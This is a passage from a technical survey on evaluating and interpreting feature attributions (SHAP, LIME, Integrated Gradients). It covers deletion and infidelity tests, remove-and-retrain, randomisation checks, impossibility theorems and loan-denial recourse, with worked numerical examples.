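A deletion test sets features to baseline values one after another, starting with the feature the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's output at each step. For photographs, testers usually delete a few per cent of the pixels at a time. The faster the output falls, the better the score. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a faster rise scores better.

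We can try this on the model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂² + 0.2*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₃⁶, whose features the three methods ranked in three different orders. The input is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.6. Deleting a feature sets it to 0. In the last row, the tester instead lowers each feature by 0.01.

| | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME with very small noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of features | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
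| Output after each deletion | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.2, 0.2, 0 |
| Output after each insertion | 0.2, 1.2, 1.6 | 0, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 1.6 |
| Total drop after each nudge | 0.012, 0.032, 0.055 | 0.020, 0.032, 0.055 | 0.023, 0.043, 0.055 |

SHAP does best on both deletion and insertion. On deletion, its three outputs add up to 0.8, compared with 1.0 for Integrated Gradients and 1.4 for LIME. When the inputs are nudged, LIME's order lowers the output fastest.

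We could have predicted these results because the deletion test uses some of the same outputs as SHAP, and the nudges are the kind of tiny change that small-noise LIME measures.

Deletion and insertion can also conflict. Of the six possible orders, the best for deletion is first, third, second. Removing the first feature lowers the output to 0.4, and removing the third lowers it to 0, because the second feature adds nothing without the first. None of the three methods gives this order, and it does no better than LIME's order on insertion.

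*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) emphasises that the baseline matters as much here as it does for the methods themselves. If the second feature's baseline were 1 instead of 0, deleting that feature would not change the output, and the first output on the deletion curve for Integrated Gradients would be 1.6 instead of 0.6.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. When Sridhar and colleagues blacked out brain scans piece by piece, the model's predictions drifted steadily towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches, which were most likely to contain the tumour. A deletion curve for a "tumour" prediction would therefore fall whatever one deleted, while a curve for a "healthy" prediction might hardly move. This may be one reason why deletion tests can give different results for different predicted classes, as Baer and colleagues note.

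Uninformative maps can also easily score well on some versions of the test. *Average Drop* multiplies a photograph by its attribution map, so that only the highlighted regions stay bright, and measures how much the model's confidence drops. A map that highlights everything leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, which dims the picture. On 1,000 photographs and four networks, this map scored about as well as real attribution methods.

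They had better results with *ROAD* (Remove and Debias), which fills deleted pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours and compares deleting the most important pixels first with deleting the least important first. It gave low scores to all the meaningless maps in their experiment. This is reassuring, but telling a real attribution from a meaningless one is much easier than choosing between two serious ones.

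### Infidelity

Deletion tests use only the order of the features. *Infidelity*, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, also uses the sizes of the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

infidelity = average of [Σ *φᵢIᵢ* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))]²

Here *φᵢ* is the score of feature *i*, and the tester lowers that feature by *Iᵢ*, an amount drawn at random from some distribution. The sum is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, the inner bracket is the actual drop, and lower infidelity is better.

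For the three-feature example, two choices of distribution give opposite results:

| Change to the input | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME with very small noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set each feature to 0 with probability ½ | 0.125 | 0.139 | 4.75 |
| Add Gaussian noise, *σ* = 0.01 | 0.00065 | 0.00062 | 0.000001 |

In the first row SHAP is best and LIME is worst, and in the second row the order is exactly reversed. (Every feature here is at a distance of 1 from its baseline. In general, one would have to divide contributions by distance first, or they would do badly just because of their units.)

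Once the tester has chosen a distribution for *I*, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit to the actual drops. For example, if the tester always removes one feature at a time, Occlusion's scores of (1.2, 1.0, 0.4) have an infidelity of zero. So anyone who can say which changes to the input matter can calculate the best attribution for those changes without comparing existing methods.

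Using real data, Han and colleagues showed the same dependence. They explained 100 life-expectancy predictions from a neural network, then altered either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. They found the same pattern with other models and with data on home-equity loans.

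The experiment is good evidence that a removal test can't show whether slopes or contributions are better. It is less informative about the three methods compared here, because on/off LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients all belong to the group that does well when features are set to zero.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed retraining the model so that unfamiliar inputs don't distort the results. Its test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), computes an attribution for every image in a dataset, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a constant, and trains a new model on the altered images. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels must have carried important information. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each attribution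 method and share of pixels replaced.

On large collections of photographs, many popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Later tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had similarly poor results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop for Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies axioms such as completeness, and concluded that benchmarks are still needed when a method satisfies such axioms.

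A less damning explanation is that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so if a method scatters its top pixels over the image, the new network can use the ones in between. It can't do this if the method marks one solid patch. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* smoothed the maps from its own method, their score rose to match the best methods in the test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

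*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out that the retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution picks out a bird so precisely that deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, the model can learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so an excellent attribution gets a bad score.

Even without these problems, ROAR tests a different model from the one we wanted to explain. Suppose a lender records both monthly and yearly income, but its model uses only yearly income. A correct attribution ranks yearly income higher. But if we delete yearly income and retrain, the new model can use monthly income and predict just as well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR is therefore better evidence of which features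 carry information in the data than of which ones the original model used.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied ROAR to two tables of real data, one for predicting income and one for predicting credit card defaults. For each method, Katakam averaged the attributions into a single ranking of the features, replaced the top ones with their means and retrained the network. Averaged over removals of up to half the features, the retrained networks had these accuracies, where lower is better for the attribution:

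| Data | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79.5% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| Credit card defaults | 75.1% | 76.3% | 74.9% |

Integrated Gradients comes first on one dataset and last on the other, and the gaps are small. On the income data, removing the 5–10% of features that SHAP or Integrated Gradients ranked highest raised accuracy slightly above the original 81.5%. Katakam attributes this to redundant features. Because ROAR used one averaged ranking per method, these results are weak evidence of whether either method explains a particular person's prediction correctly.

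### Randomising the model

If an attribution describes what a model has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to check this. They randomised a trained network's weights one layer after another, from the output backwards, and recomputed the attribution each time. The maps from the plain gradient changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method for images, barely did. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't show what the trained network learned.

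The test can reject a method, but passing it is weak evidence that the method is good, because even a meaningless calculation on the network's weights would give new numbers whenever the weights changed. SHAP and LIME use only the model's outputs, so they describe whatever function the random weights produce. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether they divide up that function's output sensibly.

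A method can also look insensitive to a model's weights when its attributions are correct. The investor in the earlier example has $100,000 in one investment and $1,000 in the other, and each contribution, measured from a baseline of zero, is the weight times the amount invested. If we replace both weights with random numbers between 0 and 10, the contributions are still exactly right each time, but the first investment ranks first unless its weight is less than a hundredth of the other's, which happens once in 200 draws. The same can happen with Integrated Gradients on images, where bright pixels score high under many different networks because they are far from a black baseline.

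*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats gradients and related methods as following many paths backwards through the network, and compares the paths instead of the finished maps. The paths clearly differed between trained and randomised networks, even when the maps looked alike. So if a map barely changes when the weights are randomised, that doesn't prove the method ignored the weights. But the user sees only the map, and may still be unable to tell the two networks apart.

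### When the tests disagree

These imperfect tests also disagree with one another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations among several popular measures of faithfulness. The method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another.

Two measures that DeYoung and colleagues designed for text show how this happens. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in output after deleting the top features, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop after deleting everything *except* the top features, so lower is better. For our three-feature example, the scores are:

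| Measure | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME with very small noise | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | SHAP |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | LIME |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | LIME |
| Sufficiency, top two | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | SHAP and Integrated Gradients |

A different method scores best on each measure, and both winners change when we look at two features instead of one. This happens because the interaction between the first two features is lost whether we delete either one or keep only one.

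Shanklin and colleagues prove that any one of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They argue that the measures can disagree without any of them being faulty, because the requirement that an explanation "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open which inputs to compare, what counts as a match and how to combine the results. Each measure settles these choices differently.

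Faithfulness measures can themselves be tested. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan and colleagues (2022) define a measure's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Calculating this requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known. Shanklin and colleagues describe the comparison as between faithful explanations and random ones. High diagnosticity is then a reason to trust a measure to rank random explanations lower, but it doesn't show that the measure can correctly rank explanations from SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

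### Planting the answer

Researchers can construct a problem where they know the correct attribution, instead of looking for it in an existing model. They might generate the data from a formula, or insert a shortcut, such as the cross in the earlier X-ray example, and check whether the attribution highlights the shortcut. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls data with such inserted elements "semi-natural".

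A cross is a useful test because we can check whether the model relies on it without using an attribution method, by erasing it and seeing whether the prediction changes. If the prediction changes but an attribution ignores the cross, something is wrong with the attribution. But the cross is the only known item in this test, so we can't use it to determine how the rest of the image should rank.

OpenXAI, a benchmark from Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), includes synthetic data whose design determines which features are relevant. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticize it and similar benchmarks for fixing relevance globally, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain one prediction at a time. They also object that the ground truth is defined without reference to the trained model, which may not have learned what the designers intended.

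Domeniconi and colleagues tried to close the second gap by controlling the data. They placed circles, squares and triangles on busy cartoon backgrounds, used the same set of backgrounds for every class, and trained networks to name the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes, but not necessarily every part of them. A network could tell a square from a circle by its corners alone, yet in the planted ground truth, all the shape's pixels are equally important. An attribution that correctly highlighted only the corners would therefore get a lower score.

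*AttributionLab* (2023) goes further and sets the network's weights by hand, so nobody has to guess what training produced. The attribution methods still disagreed with one another.

### A framework based on removing parts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the truth from the trained model itself, using their definition of importance as the drop in output after removing one part of the input. They apply it to three kinds of data:

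- Silhouettes of artificial birds, from which they can remove a wing, a beak or another part. The framework adds images with missing parts to the training data, so the altered images aren't unfamiliar to the network.
- Time series that trace the outline of each silhouette as its distance from the centre. Removing a part of the bird changes a stretch of the series.
- Tables with three features, each taking values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of sine functions exceeds 0.6. They "remove" a feature by lowering it one step.

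The main measure is *overlap*. It scales both attributions to sum to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature, so a perfect match scores 1. For silhouettes, another measure is how well each method separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Data and measure | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
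| Silhouettes, overlap | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.29 | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (0.38) |
| Silhouettes, separation | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.93 | LIME (0.93) |
| Time series, overlap | 0.007 | Not tested | 0.44 | RISE (0.52) |
| Tables, overlap | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 | Plain gradient (0.98) |

No method scores best on every test. On silhouettes, Integrated Gradients is the best of the three by one measure and barely better than guessing by the other. LIME and KernelSHAP probably separate pixels well because they score whole segments of the image, which keeps most of the attribution off the background. Some of the low scores may also come from the settings, since KernelSHAP had only 25 samples per image and, on time series, treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature.

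The plain gradient's near-perfect score on tables follows from how the framework defines the truth there. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope, so the "true" importance is almost exactly the gradient. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no external baseline, but the feature's value one step lower is itself a baseline, very close to the original value.

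In our three-feature example, changing the definition of ground truth reverses the ranking of the methods. If the truth is the effect of lowering each feature by 0.01, small-noise LIME has an overlap of 0.99, Integrated Gradients 0.83 and SHAP 0.78. The overlaps become 0.73 for LIME, 0.87 for Integrated Gradients and 0.90 for SHAP if the truth is instead the effect of setting each feature to zero.

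### A benchmark for tables

Katakam derives the ground truth from the formula that generated the data. Each of the three tasks has 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. The formula calculates a score for each of three classes, adds noise and picks the class with the highest score as the label. A neural network then learns to predict the class.

In the linear task, a feature's true importance is the size of its weight times its distance from the average. In the two nonlinear tasks, it is the slope of the class score times the feature's value. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the true importances over four repetitions, each with new data and a new network.

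| Task | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Few features, nonlinear | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Interactions between features | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

LIME did best of the three on the linear task and worst on the others, as expected from a method that fits a straight line over a wide neighbourhood. SHAP, in its DeepSHAP version, beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, had the highest rank correlation on every task, but the same paper proposes both the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

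Gradient × Input came last on the linear task and roughly tied with Integrated Gradients on the other two, even though the ground truth here, like the method, multiplies a slope by a distance. In the other benchmark, a similar match made the plain gradient win automatically. The likely reason for the difference is that Gradient × Input takes its slopes from the trained network, and these differ from the true slopes, which come from the formula.

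Two results on the nonlinear tasks suggest that the network did something other than the formula. It fitted every training label, including the ones that noise had changed, but was right on only about 85% of new cases. A network may well use the irrelevant features to memorise noisy labels. Integrated Gradients gave these features about half of its total score on these tasks, and LIME gave them more than 60%. The benchmark counts all of that as error, but some of it may accurately describe the network. Katakam accepts this possibility for cases that the network got wrong and leaves them out, but the same network made the correct predictions and may have used the irrelevant features for those too. Shuffling the irrelevant features and measuring the change in output would show how much the network used them.

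The labels also don't determine the class scores. A feature that raises all three scores by the same amount never changes which one is highest, so a classifier could predict every label correctly without using that feature, even though it receives credit in the planted truth.

This makes the benchmark better suited to testing which method recovers the process behind the data than which one describes the model. Even its results on recovering the process may not apply to other data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found Integrated Gradients slightly ahead of KernelSHAP on tabular data, while Katakam found it behind DeepSHAP. Both used small neural networks on artificial data, so their results are a weak basis for choosing a method for a hospital's or a lender's model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using such benchmarks alongside tests in real applications, not instead of them.

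### Do higher scores help people?

Even if researchers agreed on a measure of correctness, explanations that scored higher might not help anyone understand the model. Baer and colleagues tested this most directly, by giving 200 people explanations of known correctness. Participants saw curves of 200 points. Each curve had a peak or valley, spread over 30 points, that decided its class, along with random bumps of similar size. A coloured band marked the region that supposedly mattered. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it.

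| Overlap with the deciding region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing usable from an explanation that covered 70% of the right region. But the averages combine very different individual results. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

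Participants often didn't notice errors in the explanations. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the explanations were fully correct. A lender that asked applicants whether their explanations were clear would therefore learn little about whether the explanations were correct.

The experiment used invented explanations in which a single region had shifted sideways. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients make messier errors, such as spreading small scores over many irrelevant features, and these may affect people differently. Earlier studies that used real attribution methods on photographs found no clear link between correctness scores and how well people predicted a model's output. But people can often recognise the object in a photograph without any explanation, and the methods differed in how their maps looked.

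These results can't tell us whether the difference between benchmark scores of 0.64 and 0.60 is too small to matter, because the scales don't match. Baer and colleagues measured overlap with one known region, and they note that it is unclear where current methods would fall on their scale, because that depends on the measure of correctness used.

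## What an attribution lets a user conclude about the model

Attribution scores can lead users to false conclusions about the model, even when SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly. If income has a large positive score, an applicant may wrongly conclude that a higher income would help her. If a feature has a score of zero, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

### One feature is enough

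If a model has a single feature *x*, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, every complete method must give *x* the score *f*(1) − *f*(0), because there are no other features to receive part of it.

| Model | Score | Slope at the input | Output when *x* rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* − *x*² | 0 | −1 | Falls from 0 to −0.11 |
| 3*x* − 2*x*² | +1 | −1 | Falls from 1 to 0.88 |

In the first model, *x* has a score of zero, but changing *x* still changes the output. In the second, the score is positive, but raising *x* lowers the output, because the output peaks at *x* = 0.75 and is falling at the input, *x* = 1. The scores correctly compare the output at 1 with the output at 0, but they don't show how the output changes when *x* rises slightly above 1.

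For any model of the form *ax* + *bx*², the score is *a* + *b* and the slope at the input is *a* + 2*b*. The slope is the score plus *b*, so a user who knows only the score can't work out even the sign of the slope.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers do draw such conclusions, citing a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

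### Inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues study how much a user can learn in general by treating her inference as a hypothesis test. She picks one feature and a range around its current value, then considers two ways the output might behave as the feature moves through that range while the others stay fixed, such as rising or falling. She uses the attribution to choose between the two by any rule she likes, including a randomized one.

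Two numbers measure how good the rule is. *Specificity* is its lowest chance of being right among all models with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is its lowest chance among all models with the second. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Tossing a coin scores ½ on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 on specificity and 1 on sensitivity. The two scores add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the attribution.

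The theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method, no rule can do better than this:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A method has *linearity* here if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, it scores each feature using only that feature's function. The Integrated Gradients axiom of the same name is about weighted sums of whole models. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP are both complete and linear. Conditional SHAP isn't linear in this sense, since it gave credit to years of education in a model that used only income. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but haven't proved one. LIME and the plain gradient aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

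The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Part of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. If the baseline is the training data, one training case outside the range is enough. The feature must also be continuous, though the same argument works for discrete features with more than a few values.
- The model could be any member of a rich class. Whatever the behaviour inside the range, the class must include models that behave that way and continue in straight pieces outside it. Reasonably large neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition, but linear models don't.

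### Two models with the same score

We can see why the theorem holds from two models of one feature, again with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The user wants to know whether the output rises or falls between 0.8 and 1.2. Each model's output follows straight lines between these points:

| *x* | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Falling model | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

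Both models give 1 at the input and 0.5 at the baseline, so every complete method gives both a score of 0.5. Suppose the user's rule answers "rises" with probability *q* for this score. It is then right about the first model with probability *q* and about the second with probability 1 − *q*. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so one is at most *q*, the other is at most 1 − *q*, and their sum is at most 1.

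The general proof works the same way. The model behaves as the user's hypothesis requires inside the range and follows a straight line outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the slope of that line until the average output over the baseline produces the score they want, so any local behaviour can go with any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features leaves this feature's score unchanged. The other features' scores don't distinguish the two models either, since those can also match.

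Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. If we keep the rising model unchanged between 0.8 and 1.2 but lower its output at 0 from 0.5 to −1, its score rises from 0.5 to 2. The no-free-lunch theorem discussed earlier guarantees only that a surrogate fails somewhere, whereas here the inference fails in the range the user asked about.

### Recourse and spurious features

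Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. The first is *recourse*, finding a change that would improve someone's outcome. In their version, the user asks whether the average output is higher for feature values just above the current one or just below it. The second is spotting *spurious features*, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The user asks whether the output stays the same under small changes to the feature or moves by at least *ε*. Both tasks have pairs of models like the two above, so neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients can guarantee better results than guessing.

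The plain gradient does better on one related task. It provably reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change in that feature is small enough. But how small depends on the model, so a user who doesn't know how quickly her model's gradient changes can't tell whether a given change is small enough.

These results concern the worst case, and a rule that fails there could still be right about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average over models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input set to 1. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

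The calculation works only if the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from the formal statement. A single baseline of 0.9 with *n* = 2 satisfies the stated conditions, but the signs then differ in only about 1% of the models, because the score compares two nearby inputs and is almost a slope.

### Eight datasets

To test whether networks trained on real data behave better than these constructed examples, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's output at 20 values, which gave them the true answers for both tasks. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using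 the signed score for recourse and the size of the score for spurious features, with 40 different cut-offs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to its average.

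LIME's advantage is unsurprising because both tasks concern small changes, and the version tested uses small Gaussian noise, which makes its coefficients slopes.

The recourse results also depend on the experiment's rule for interpreting scores, under which a negative score for income would mean that more income lowers the output. Even in a linear model where income has a positive weight, a below-average income gets a negative SHAP score, so the rule gives the wrong direction. If incomes are spread symmetrically around the average, the rule is right only half the time, although dividing each score by the income's difference from the average would recover the weight exactly. With the minimum as the baseline, no difference is negative, so the sign is always right for a linear model. This may be why that baseline did better.

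The experiment is therefore good evidence against treating the sign of a SHAP score as advice, as Bilodeau and colleagues note other researchers have done. It is weaker evidence about how much a careful user could learn from the same scores.

### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Some later papers instead describe it as a conflict between axioms. According to Sarpong and Commey, it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove in their appendix.

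The one-feature examples don't explain why methods disagree, because all complete methods return the same score on them. That score is equally misleading whichever method produced it. A user who finds that SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree has therefore learned nothing about which way the output would move.

The theorem also covers only questions about how the output changes near the input, and it assumes the user knows nothing about her model except that it belongs to a rich class. A user with more knowledge of her model may be able to infer more from an attribution.

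### Models that can't bend sharply

A score can be useful evidence of how the output responds to a small change in *x* if the user also knows a limit on how sharply the model curves. For *ax* + *bx*², suppose the user knows that *b* is between −0.2 and 0.2. A score of 1 then means that the slope is between 0.8 and 1.2, so a slightly higher *x* raises the output.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this more generally in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models the user considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this last step makes the set of models less complex. They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random labels, so an explanation that rules out only a few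 odd models doesn't count as informative.

By this standard, marginal SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. An input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other points with leaves small enough to exclude every point that shares a feature value with the input. A user who knows the SHAP values can therefore infer almost nothing about the tree's outputs elsewhere. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited.

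Similarly, gradients aren't informative about differentiable functions in general, but they become informative if there is a limit on the slopes and on how quickly the slopes change. A limit on the slopes alone isn't enough, which fits a remark by Bilodeau and colleagues that their theorem still holds under such a limit. The gradient is also informative if the slopes are limited and the lender guarantees that its explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant.

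Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such guarantees, current explanations of single predictions give users no tangible information about complex models. They find it hard to imagine that these explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, because training on real data rules out most of the strange functions a deep tree could represent. However, an explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces complexity at all, so an applicant may still not learn from an informative SHAP value whether to raise her income.

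### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, then running the model on inputs that answer it directly. They did this in their own experiments to get the true answers, using 20 runs of the model per feature. The KernelSHAP estimates they were checking used 100 background cases and 500 sets of features.

To test whether a model is sensitive to a feature, they draw random values from a range of width *δ* and check whether the output changes. If the model ignores the feature, the test never gives a false alarm. If the output changes by at least *ε* somewhere in the range and its slope is never steeper than *L*, then some change must be visible up to a distance of *ε*/*L* on either side of that point. A random value falls inside this stretch with probability 2*ε*/(*Lδ*), so *n* queries detect the change with probability at least

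1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))*ⁿ*

Suppose *L* = 1, the range is 0.05 wide and the user cares about changes of 0.01. Each query then has a 40% chance of success, and five queries together have a 92% chance. With a single feature, five evenly spaced values would be certain to find the change.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, each query has a 0.4¹⁰ chance of detecting it, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting such a watermark with 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 queries. Their formula assumes that the largest change isn't near the edge of the tested region. If it occurs only where all ten pixels are at their limits, the chance per query falls to 0.2¹⁰, and reaching 90% takes about 22 million queries. They also prove that no other way of choosing the queries does much better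 in the worst case.

The user also needs to know *L*. A decision tree has no such limit because its output jumps, and any number of random queries could miss a narrow enough jump.

### Querying models that deny loans

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies direct querying to loan denials. It defines a feature's *responsiveness* as the share of possible changes to it that would get the applicant approved. In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Adding a guarantor would get her approved, so that feature scores 1. She can't change her age, so it scores 0.

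American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and they often choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME. Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and listed each rejected applicant's top four features. They then checked how often a list contained at least one feature that could reverse the decision by itself. For logistic regression, the results were:

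| Data | Rejected applicants with such a feature | LIME lists one | SHAP lists one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |

A logistic regression's output always moves in the same direction as a feature rises, so curvature can't be the cause here. Applicants could not change many of the listed features, such as age, and changing others could not move the score far enough to reach the threshold. When Cheon and colleagues restricted SHAP's list to changeable features, its result on German Credit rose from 0% to 34.9%.

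With a more flexible model, a set of gradient-boosted trees, they also found applicants who resembled the one-feature examples. One had a monthly income of $4,100 and could get approved only by *lowering* it by at least $581. Another, who was using 99% of her available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%.

The SHAP scores can still be correct, because age may be a main reason for a denial. The same legal notices are also meant to expose discrimination and errors in an applicant's records, and for those purposes a feature she can't change may be the most important one to list.

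Responsiveness counts every possible change equally unless someone specifies how hard each one is to make. It also considers one feature at a time. On the home-equity data, 36.8% of rejected applicants could get approved only by changing several features together, and 22.2% could not get approved at all. Both groups have a responsiveness of zero for every feature, so telling them apart takes further queries.

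### Correlated features and retrained models

Direct queries, like attributions, describe only the model in use. Caraker and colleagues study the effects of retraining the model. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues published their theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

Correlated features can have opposite orders of importance in equally good models. For example, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, while a run with a different random seed may produce one that relies mostly on the debt-to-income ratio.

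The preprint's main claim is that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in a definite order, all at once. (Caraker and colleagues call the last property "complete", a different use of the word from the one that means scores add up to the prediction.) The proof is short. If one model relies more on income and another more on the ratio, a faithful ranking must put income higher for the first model and the ratio higher for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it must either be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two features tied.

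The conclusion is hard to dispute if the premise holds, and Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer. Its practical importance depends on how often the premise holds. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also write that ranking a correlated pair amounts to a coin flip, but this should apply only when the two features are nearly interchangeable. If income predicts repayment much better than the ratio does, income will rank higher in most training runs even though the two are correlated.

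Here a single method ranks the features of several models differently, and each ranking may be correct for its model, whereas SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree about one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly. Their rankings also measure a feature's importance across a whole dataset rather than in one prediction.

To address this, they average the SHAP importances of 25 or more retrained models and report interchangeable features as tied. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about repayment. It is less useful to our rejected applicant, because the average may show income and the debt ratio as tied even if the model that scored her relied almost entirely on income.

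## What to do when attributions disagree

Someone with two conflicting rankings can look for the source of the conflict, choose the method that fits her question, combine the rankings or change the model. Krishna and colleagues concluded that there was no official or consistent way to resolve such conflicts, but researchers have proposed ways to do each of these.

### Finding the source of the conflict

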